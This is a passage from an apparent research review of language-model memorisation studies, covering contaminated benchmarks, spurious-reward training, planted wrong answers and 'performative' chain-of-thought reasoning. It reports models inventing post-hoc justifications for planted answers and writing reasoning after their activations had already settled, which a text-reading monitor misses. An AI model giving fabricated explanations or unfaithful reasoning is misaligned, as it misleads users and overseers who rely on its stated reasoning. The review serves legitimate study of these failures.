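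The example given of improved logic is less persuasive. The problem was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. Both versions of the model began by wrongly evaluating "False or not (True)" as True. The original then combined this with the last False using "or" and answered True. The edited model used "and" and answered False, which is correct despite the earlier mistake.

### Memorised or only narrowly used

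A component can look flat because it stores one text or because few texts require it. Suppose a component for addition has a curvature of 10 on ten texts out of 1,000 and none on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1, the same as that of the component that recites the licence. K-FAC can't distinguish the two, even if the addition component works for sums that weren't in the training data.

Merullo and colleagues accept that arithmetic may depend on precise and sophisticated structure rather than memorised sums. Goodfire, where they work, compares models' arithmetic to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. Claude 3.5 Haiku's table of digit pairs is similar, since each entry is narrow but useful for many sums.

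Surviving the edit also does not show that a model infers an answer. Accuracy barely fell on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on company chief executives. The model presumably retrieves both kinds of fact from its weights. The difference seems to depend on how often facts of that kind appeared in the training text, although the researchers had only a rough measure of this, taken from an earlier OLMo model.

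Which components look flat also depends on the data used to measure curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this in small image classifiers, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. In one experiment, 10% of the training labels were wrong. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, keeping the most curved directions across the whole network preserved the real task and suppressed the wrong labels. When they included the wrongly labelled images, this separation broke down.

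The separation also varied between layers. Another classifier had memorised 500 images of random noise. In its first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise stayed below 30%. In its last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no cut-off could separate the real images from the noise.

Bernstein and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why such edits can remove something useful. Their simplified model has *d* irrelevant inputs, each with a variance of 1, and the equivalent of *m* training examples. A useful input becomes mixed up with the irrelevant ones if its variance is below

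1 + √(d/m)

With 100 irrelevant inputs and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. An input with a variance of 1.2 would help the model predict, but removing the weakest directions would probably discard much of that input along with the noise.

To test whether language models store sums separately, researchers could also measure curvature on text full of sums that don't appear in the final arithmetic test. If the model uses a shared mechanism for addition, the components involved should show high curvature, so the edit should spare them. If it stores each sum separately, measuring curvature on other sums shouldn't protect the ones in the test.

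### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by estimating how much each of five million training documents had influenced two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation, and the models wrote out their working.

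A document's *influence* is roughly how much the log-probability of the model's answer would rise if the document were added to the training data. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so the researchers used an approximation:

influence of x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on document *x*, ∇f is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer, and H is the curvature of the loss, estimated with a refinement of K-FAC. Multiplying by H⁻¹ emphasizes flat directions, because a document can move the model's weights further along them. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing the most influential documents and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

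For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The most influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, and for all 20 of these questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or computer code for doing so.

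The answers to the mathematical questions may have been missing from the five million documents, though this is unlikely to be the main explanation for arithmetic. A search of part of the collection found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that were not among the most influential. But it found answers to only three steps for slopes and equations. The larger model was given no other mathematical tasks, so its score of zero is much weaker evidence.

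The researchers also measured how closely the five million documents' influence on one question correlated with their influence on another. When two mathematical questions had the same wording and steps but different numbers, the correlation was often about 0.9. For pairs of factual questions, it averaged only 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. This suggests that the models drew on many of the same documents when applying the same procedure, but on different documents for each fact.

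Layout accounts for some of this. Ruis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between two questions that needed the same kind of calculation but had differently formatted solutions. A slope question and a similar-looking one that required no reasoning had a correlation of 0.2. The scores also cover the model's whole written solution, so a document from which the model learned how to set out its working may outrank one that contains 7 − 4 = 3.

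These results fit the sheep problem fairly well. OLMo kept the procedure for solving the problem, which it could have learned from many documents, and lost a more specialised skill. The results also make it less likely that arithmetic is fragile because models store each sum separately, since documents containing the sums had little influence. But the two studies used different models, and only 20 of the questions were about arithmetic.

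### Reciting without remembering

A model can sometimes recite a text word for word by continuing a pattern instead of retrieving the text from memory. Suppose a file contains commands to draw an arrow from R23 to Y3 and another from R24 to Y4. Even someone who has never seen the file could easily predict that the next command draws an arrow from R25 to Y5.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for such differences in three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from maps of the model's attention, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

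Prashanth and colleagues had separated memorised passages into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and all others. The image networks often confused these groups. Their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 64.7% for the worst group. Another classification worked much better, with an F1 score of at least 89.0% for every group. It separated passages the model had not memorised from "guess" and "recall" passages. A passage counted as a guess if it followed a template or if its second half largely repeated its first. Having only three groups makes the task easier, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

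Attention in the lower layers, especially between repeated pieces of text, was most useful for identifying guesses. For recalled passages, the most useful attention was in the last layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of passage produce different attention patterns, but much weaker evidence that they involve different memory mechanisms. The researchers defined guesses by repetition in the text, and repetition produces diagonal lines in an attention map whether or not the model has memorised anything. They also didn't test whether removing or changing any attention stopped recitation.

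### Removing one attention head

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed parts of Pythia-1B and tested whether it could still recite 64 memorised passages. Half of the passages had more than five copies in the training data, and half had five or fewer. When they set the weights of one attention head in the first layer to zero, the model could recite only five of the frequent passages and one of the rare ones. Removing most of the other heads they tried had little effect.

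The edit also raised loss on other passages by about 0.25, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 22% less probability on average. Exact recitation is very sensitive to small disturbances. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 32 tokens without a mistake 72% of the time. At 90% accuracy per token, it will do so only 3% of the time. Even without an edit, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

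In models with 1.4 billion weights or more, removing a single head no longer had this effect. The researchers tested only the heads in three attention layers of each model, so they may have missed an important one. They suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies.

The head's location is hard to reconcile with the account by Dentan and colleagues, who associate the lower layers with guesses and the last layers with recall. Eichin and colleagues had excluded code and repetitive passages, so most of their passages should have counted as recall, yet a head in the first layer was essential. Perhaps this head helps the model recognise a passage, and later layers supply the words. Removing either would then stop the recitation, even if the head stored none of the text.

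A different intervention worked in larger models too. The researchers estimated how much each weight had helped the model learn the memorised passages, then set the most important ones to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about two in every 100,000 weights stopped recitation almost completely and raised loss on other text by less than 0.1. Similar edits worked in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. A small set of weights can therefore be essential for recitation even when no single head is essential.

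## Leaked benchmark answers and planted memories

Recitation is easy to recognise, but a remembered answer to a mathematics problem looks the same as one the model has worked out. This is a problem for benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models, because their questions and answers often end up in training data.

Some researchers examine questions that have probably leaked into a model's training data. Others plant wrong answers in a model so that they know exactly what it has memorised.

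### Better scores from random rewards

Much of this work began with a strange result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba that specialises in mathematics. Normally the model writes several solutions to each problem, and those with the right answer earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. Training then makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers replaced these rewards with much worse ones and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy had been 49.4% before training:

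| Solutions that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. Llama and OLMo models hardly ever improved with random or wrong rewards.

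Noise can have a consistent effect because the training algorithm sets limits on how far one round of updates should move a token's probability, for example 20% in either direction. Once the probability passes a limit, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further and keeps those that would bring it back. Random pushes cancel out between the limits, so the only consistent effect is this pull back from beyond them. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pulls balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward pull from below the lower limit remains, so the token's probability tends to rise.

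Random rewards therefore make the model do more of what it was already likely to do. When Shao and colleagues turned off the limits, the model no longer improved reliably, and results varied widely between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that this kind of training mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability, and that the model isn't learning from the rewards.

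This evidence doesn't show which of Qwen's existing tendencies was so useful. Qwen may have been recalling answers it had seen, or it may have had a good way of solving problems that it didn't always use.

### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for recall in *Reasoning or Memorization? Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination*. They tested for contamination by showing a model the first part of a question and letting it continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the MATH-500 question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

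The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly after seeing 60% of it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when shown the first 80% of the question. But guessing can't explain the MATH-500 result, especially since Qwen still completed 39.2% of those questions from the first 40%. The contrast with newer problems makes it almost certain that many MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

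It is much less certain that Qwen retrieves the answers. After seeing 60% of each MATH-500 question, it answered 53.6% of them correctly, which Wu and colleagues treat as further evidence of contamination. But the model can solve a question like any other once it has written out the rest. In the example, a model that remembers only the question could work out the answer, because 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1.

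A better test is to alter the question. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when the numbers in common benchmark questions were changed. This is evidence against the model only looking up final answers, though it may have memorised the method for each question.

### Abilities the model already had

Shao and colleagues' rival explanation is that training draws out a useful habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the program and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote a program and 28.0% when it didn't. After training on random or wrong rewards, it wrote programs in roughly 90% or more of its answers.

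To test whether the programs mattered, the researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which may be why random rewards don't help Llama.

Programs also explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model improved just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. Even before training, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the standard chat template, the markers that show who is speaking. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered performance lost to the template.

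To test whether recall or ability explained the original result, they generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which Qwen can't have seen, and trained the model on those with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. They argue that random rewards should have helped here too if mathematical ability were enough to explain the original result.

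This doesn't follow, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. One of them has the answer 6490.42220471333. Writing a program without running it can help a model organise the steps of a competition problem, but it is little help in calculating eleven decimal places. The researchers also had to change the reward to give partial credit for nearly right answers, because the model hardly ever got one exactly right.

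Comparing two years of the same competition is fairer. In Shao and colleagues' tests, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, every reward other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This favours recall as the explanation, but each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

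The two explanations are compatible. Qwen may have learned to write programs from worked solutions to these same questions. If so, starting a program could help it recall the rest of the solution. It stopped writing programs when the researchers retold a question as a different story. Both groups accept that random rewards teach the model little or nothing new. Shao and colleagues say in a 2026 revision that such gains need not reflect improved capability.

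### Perplexity during training

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. They began with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | question, earlier answer tokens))

The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1/4, and 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1.

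Yan and colleagues measured perplexity at four points while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, whose questions Qwen could not complete, both stayed high. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They call the pattern in Qwen a "Perplexity Paradox" and take it as a sign that the model loses some of its general command of language in order to retrieve stored answers.

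A less paradoxical explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on the solutions it writes and not on the wording of the questions, so its predictions of that wording can get worse. Any model that gets better at a test should also give the right answers a higher probability, whether it remembers them or works them out. The Llama and OLMo models did not improve, so they can't show what improvement without recall would look like. To show that, the researchers would have needed a model that had learned from correct rewards to solve new problems.

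### Which questions count as leaked

For most of their other experiments, Yan and colleagues called a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if the model got it right both times. This definition assumes what the experiments are supposed to show. A question could also change from wrong to right because the model had started writing programs, started putting its answer in the required box or stopped repeating itself.

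Their own results show how unreliable the labels are. By definition, the original model should get every leaked question wrong. When they tested it again, it got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right and 50% of those from MinervaMath. It could already solve many of these questions, and had presumably missed them the first time by bad luck or because of the prompt.

MinervaMath is a doubtful choice for another reason. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because the model's score on it rose sharply, but Qwen completed only one of its 272 questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

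Researchers could get much better labels from the half-question test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the original model can complete roughly half of them, and researchers could identify these questions before any training. If the gain comes from stored answers, it should be concentrated in the questions the model can complete.

### Patching the trained model into the original

Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible for the improvement. They ran the original model, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the trained model, and measured how much of the improvement this restored. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the swap as between leaked and stable questions.) Replacing MLP activations restored more than replacing attention activations. The effect was large from the early layers through layer 20 of 28, then dropped suddenly at layer 21.

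They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Patching earlier layers worked about as well, so the patching results alone don't single out those three. But a probe distinguished leaked from stable questions best at layer 20, and the updates each layer makes to the residual stream differed most between the two groups at layers 18 to 20. Stable questions are probably easier on average, though, so both measures may reflect difficulty.

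More fundamentally, patching can show where the effect of training passes through the model but not whether that effect is recall, because any learned improvement would give a positive result. If training had taught the model a better way to solve equations, for example, the trained model's activations would contain better intermediate results, and copying them into the original model would improve its answers too.

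Llama and OLMo are not useful comparisons because they had almost no improvement for patching to restore. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, is a better comparison because it could also complete leaked questions and its scores also rose a lot. Patching did not produce the same peak in its middle layers. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination, but we would also expect this result if the peak had little to do with contamination.

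In another experiment, they restored the original weights in some of the trained model's MLP layers. The table gives accuracy on the questions they had labelled as leaked:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18 to 20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21 and 22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Layers 18 to 20 clearly contribute to the gain, but they aren't enough to produce it. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset all the others to their original weights, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, slightly worse than the original model's.

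On the clean LiveMathBench, restoring layers didn't affect the questions that had turned from wrong to right, as the recall explanation predicts. It did affect the stable questions, which is the reverse of the pattern on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. Such differences could also explain what they found on MATH-500.

### Turning neurons up and down

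Yan and colleagues also tried to control recall by scaling the activations of ten neurons in a layer. On the contaminated benchmarks, suppressing the chosen neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling them had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

However, they used the correct answer to choose the neurons. Each neuron's score was

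|k| · (1 + λ · share of the answer's tokens that the neuron promotes)

where *k* is the neuron's activation and λ sets how much the answer counts. If the answer is 2, this favours neurons that make the model more likely to write "2". Amplifying them should help a model that is working out the answer as well as one that is recalling it. The lack of a consistent effect on LiveMathBench is some evidence against this objection, but the model was right on only 21% of those questions, so there was less for suppression to disrupt.

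One question asks for the sum of an infinite series of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, which is 2. With the neurons set to three times their normal strength, the model wrote a program, invented its output and concluded that the sum approaches 2. The invented output had already risen past 2, to 2.519, so the answer can't have come from that calculation. This looks like clear recall, but the answer may have come from the researchers, who had chosen the neurons knowing that it was 2.

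A second case has a similar weakness. The model had to rewrite −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and give a + b, which is −1 + 5 = 4. In one attempt, its program left the upper bound at 4 instead of adding 1 to get 5, so the model answered 3. The logit lens showed that several late layers still promoted 4, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a stored answer that didn't reach the output. But 4 was also the program's incorrect upper bound, so the layers may have been promoting a number from the model's own working.

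The researchers also built a detector for practical use. A probe at layer 19 checks each question for a leak, and if it detects one, the system halves the activations of 50 neurons. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions where the answer had changed from wrong to right, and the intervention made the model fail on 19 of the 128. The probe flagged only three of 330 questions from four newer benchmarks.

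That difference is impressive, but the probe may be detecting the style of MATH-500 rather than recall. New questions written in the same style would test this. The 19 failures are also hard to interpret. The 128 questions were selected from those the trained model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score, and the researchers didn't report the effect of suppressing 50 random neurons.

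### RADAR

*RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general detector that would not need to compare a model before and after training. It classifies each prompt as recall or reasoning from 37 measurements, including how early the model becomes confident of the next word, how widely its attention heads spread their attention and how much its activations vary. If a question that should need reasoning looks like recall, the detector would report possible contamination.

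They trained four classifiers on 30 prompts, half of each kind, and combined their votes. The model under study was DialoGPT-medium, a small chatbot from Microsoft. On 100 new prompts, the detector was right 93% of the time:

| Type of prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clear recall | 20 of 20 |
| Clear reasoning | 20 of 20 |
| Complex reasoning | 30 of 30 |
| Challenging or ambiguous | 23 of 30 |

The detector may be responding only to wording. One recall prompt was "The capital of France is" and one reasoning prompt was "If X is the capital of France, then X is". A rule that labels a prompt as reasoning if it begins with "If" would correctly classify seven of the paper's eight examples. The exception is "What is the sum of 10 and 15?", which belongs to the challenging group.

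The detector classified 23 of the 30 challenging prompts correctly, one fewer than if it had labelled them all recall. Kattamuri and colleagues also report that it was right on 97.7% of all recall prompts and 89.3% of all reasoning prompts. Those figures fit only if there were 44 recall prompts with one error and 56 reasoning prompts with six. The detector made no errors on the clear and complex prompts, so the challenging group must have contained 24 recall prompts and six reasoning prompts, and the detector got all six reasoning prompts wrong.

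Some of the measurements also have misleading names. "Factual head activation" is roughly 1/H, where H is the average spread of attention. Its counterpart for reasoning is H/3, so the two contain the same information. Both vary with prompt length, and the example reasoning prompts are mostly longer.

The main results include no classifier that uses wording alone and no question known to have leaked. RADAR therefore hasn't yet been tested on the task it is meant for.

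### Planting a wrong answer

Recall and reasoning usually lead to the same answer on leaked questions, so nobody can be sure which one the model used. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models memorise wrong answers. They studied models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Their main experiments used multiple-choice questions that each model normally got right.

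For each question, the researchers chose the wrong option to which the model assigned the highest probability and fine-tuned the model to give that answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it gave the planted answer to 87.5% to 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject. Its accuracy in subjects outside the fine-tuning hardly changed, so the training had not damaged the model in general.

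The researchers also report that the planted answers survived paraphrasing, but this evidence is doubtful. In every subject, the success rate for paraphrased questions is identical to the rate for the original questions. The researchers say each rate comes from 50 questions, which could not produce a figure such as 97.5%.

They then let the model reason before answering. The *retrieval success rate* is the share of questions on which it still gave the planted answer.

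In a second intervention, aimed at the reasoning, the researchers added a misleading cue such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'" to the model's own chain of thought and let the model continue. The *reasoning success rate* is the share of questions on which the model then switched to the answer in the cue.

In a third set of tests, they used both interventions at once. Sometimes the planted answer and the cue agreed. In the "tug-of-war" condition, they pointed to different wrong answers. The table shows the results for a separate set of 400 questions without multiple-choice options:

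| Model | Planted answer alone | Cue alone | Both, same answer | Tug-of-war: planted answer | Tug-of-war: cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 55.2% | 12.1% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

The planted answers are good evidence that memory can override written reasoning. R1-Llama-8B wrote a full chain of thought and still gave the planted answer almost a third of the time.

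When both interventions pointed to the same answer, they worked better than either alone. Wang and colleagues call this synergy, but the combined success rates are close to what two independent influences would produce. If the interventions were independent, the separate rates in the table imply that at least one would succeed 70%, 75%, 41% and 30% of the time, respectively.

The tug-of-war results are harder to explain. If the cue and the planted answer simply competed, each should prevail less often than it does alone. This held for both only in R1-Llama-8B. In R1-Qwen-7B, adding a cue for a different answer raised the planted answer's rate from 29.2% to 55.2%. Perhaps the cue made the model drop its original conclusion without adopting the cued answer.

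It is also unclear how much the cue reveals about reasoning, because an expert's opinion is not a step in a calculation. A model that works out the answer and then ignores the opinion may be reasoning better than one that adopts it. Wang and colleagues treat a high rate as evidence that the chain of thought affects the answer, and a low rate as evidence that the model is confident in its reasoning. The rate seems to measure mainly how easily a suggestion changes the model's answer.

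### Invented justifications

When a model gave the planted answer, its chain of thought often argued for that answer. Before fine-tuning, R1-Qwen-7B correctly said that the Krebs cycle takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After fine-tuning, it answered that the cycle takes place in the space between the two mitochondrial membranes, and claimed that most of the steps happen there. The fine-tuning had paired the question with an answer but no explanation, so the model must have produced the explanation itself.

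Wang and colleagues call this "post-hoc explanation" and measure it as the share of all questions on which the model's answer and the conclusion of its chain of thought both match the planted answer. The rate was much higher in distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's written solutions, than in models the researchers classed as trained by reinforcement learning. It was also lower in larger models.

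Part of this difference arises because a model that gives planted answers more often has more chances to justify them. If one model gives them on 40% of questions and another on 10%, and each justifies half of them, the first will justify planted answers on 20% of all questions and the second on 5%. A comparison of how readily models invent reasons should use the share of planted answers that each model justifies.

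The researchers also stopped the model after each step of its reasoning and checked which answer it favoured. In the examples where the model followed the planted memory, the planted answer was ahead throughout. In those where it followed its reasoning, the planted answer started high and declined as the model wrote, while the original answer rose. This supports describing the explanations as post hoc, because the planted answer was ahead before the model had written any argument for it.

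### Distilled and reinforcement-trained models

The distilled models were also more vulnerable to planted answers and cues. Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation encourages retrieval and that reinforcement learning encourages reasoning. But the two groups of models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

Their own training experiment is a better comparison, because it starts from the same model. They gave two distilled models further training by reinforcement learning on about 1,350 questions in mathematics and logic, then repeated the tug-of-war:

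| Model | Cue wins | Planted answer wins | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 37.8% → 25.9% | 38.1% → 26.2% | 72.5% → 86.9% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76.2% → 35.6% | 5.9% → 23.1% | 76.9% → 93.2% |

After reinforcement learning, both models were more accurate and harder to mislead overall, but the balance between memory and the cue did not shift as expected. In R1-Llama-8B, the planted answer accounted for half of the successful interventions both before and after training. In R1-Qwen-7B, its share rose from 7% to 39%. The paper emphasises the fall in the combined rate, but R1-Qwen-7B followed the planted answer almost four times as often after training.

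One explanation is that R1-Qwen-7B had followed the cue so often that memory rarely determined its answer. Once the model had learned to ignore the cue, the planted answer could affect its output. That would be consistent with stronger reasoning, but it would also mean that the tug-of-war rates don't reliably measure how much a model relies on memory.

Wang and colleagues also worry that models earn rewards during training by recalling answers, which would reinforce bad reasoning along with good. Their method, FARL, alternates reinforcement learning with steps that make the model forget the answers to its training questions. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, FARL raised accuracy on mathematics and logic by 2.2 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 0.8 in the other. On other subjects, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points in both. If recall was distorting the rewards, the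 effect was apparently small.

### Attention heads that predict which answer wins

To find where the two influences meet, Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each attention head's activations to predict whether an intervention would succeed or, in the tug-of-war, which side would win. The most predictive heads were in layers 12 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 15 to 20 in R1-Qwen-7B, and 12 to 18 in Phi4-mini. Within each model, the locations were similar across subjects and types of intervention.

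The question had the same wording whichever answer the model gave, which removes the main weakness of comparing trivia with mathematics. The classifiers could still have learned which questions are easy to disrupt. Planted answers would also be a good test of the reasoning direction that Hong and colleagues proposed.

The researchers then ran a causal test in R1-Llama-8B, using the 5% of heads that best predicted the outcome. They took questions on which the fine-tuned model gave the planted answer and replaced these heads' activations with those from the original model. This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model made it give the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

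This evidence is much stronger than the patching results for Qwen2.5-Math, because the effects were large in both directions, there was a control with random heads, and each swap produced one particular answer. A stricter control would have drawn the random heads from the same middle layers, since heads elsewhere may have little influence on any answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these heads control whether the model relies on reasoning or memory. But the heads may only carry the chosen answer. If they transmit "B" in one run and "D" in the other, copying their output between runs will change the answer even if the choice between reasoning and memory is made elsewhere in the model.

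Activations from a different question could separate these possibilities. Suppose the planted answer to one question is D but reasoning leads to B, and on another question the model followed its reasoning instead of the planted answer and chose A. The heads' activations from the second question are then copied into the first. If the model now answers B, the heads control whether it uses reasoning or the planted answer, and if it answers A, they carry the answer itself.

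Planted memories may also differ from natural ones. The models learned the planted answers in eight rounds of fine-tuning on questions paired with wrong answers, without worked solutions. Qwen's original training data probably included the MATH-500 questions, often with worked solutions, so its memory of an answer may be linked to its memory of the solution. Heads that carry a planted answer may therefore have no special role when a model recalls a leaked one.

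## Written reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Models with planted answers sometimes favoured them before writing any argument, and something similar may happen in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large models that write long chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They call written reasoning "performative" if the model keeps working through a question when its activations already point firmly to an answer.

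### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

The researchers used multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from the much harder GPQA Diamond. At many points in each chain of thought, they used three methods to try to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong.

One was an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token written so far and combines them all. Its accuracy on R1's MMLU answers was 88.0%, averaged over every point in the chain. An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, averaged only 31.9%.

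In another method, *forced answering*, the researchers cut off the chain of thought, added text that closed the reasoning and began an answer, and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.

Finally, they had a *monitor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge which answer the model seemed likely to give. They told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't clearly indicate an answer.

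On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were fairly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

### The performativity rate

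The *performativity rate* measures how fast the monitor catches up. Boppana and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the chain, then average the difference between the slopes:

rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over the chain, and the monitor's from 20% to 100%. The average slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.6. If both rise by 60 percentage points, the rate is 0. The researchers also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe:

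| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They conclude that models' reasoning is genuine on hard questions and performative on easy ones. The contrast is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. A low rate also doesn't mean that the text reveals as much as the activations do, since the rate would be 0 even if the monitor stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout.

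The monitor has no evidence until the model writes something, so the rate will be high for any question the model can answer at once. A pupil who does a sum in their head and then writes out the working for the teacher would also get a high rate.

### Backtracking, model size and stopping early

Gemini also marked the steps where a model corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 2.0 marked steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

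In the abstract, Boppana and colleagues write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Finding half as many in high-confidence responses is a much weaker result, and easy questions could cause both the high confidence and the fewer second thoughts. The researchers also found no consistent link between when the probe's confidence shifted and when the model reconsidered. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and the results depended heavily on the settings. A "wait" in the text is therefore poor evidence that the model's preferred answer changed at that moment.

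In smaller models, the answer was harder to read early. Boppana and colleagues tested four Qwen models that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. Average probe accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% in the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, to 73.4% in the largest, with 32 billion. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more knowledge in their weights. But larger models can often also do more computation before they write anything, which would have the same effect.

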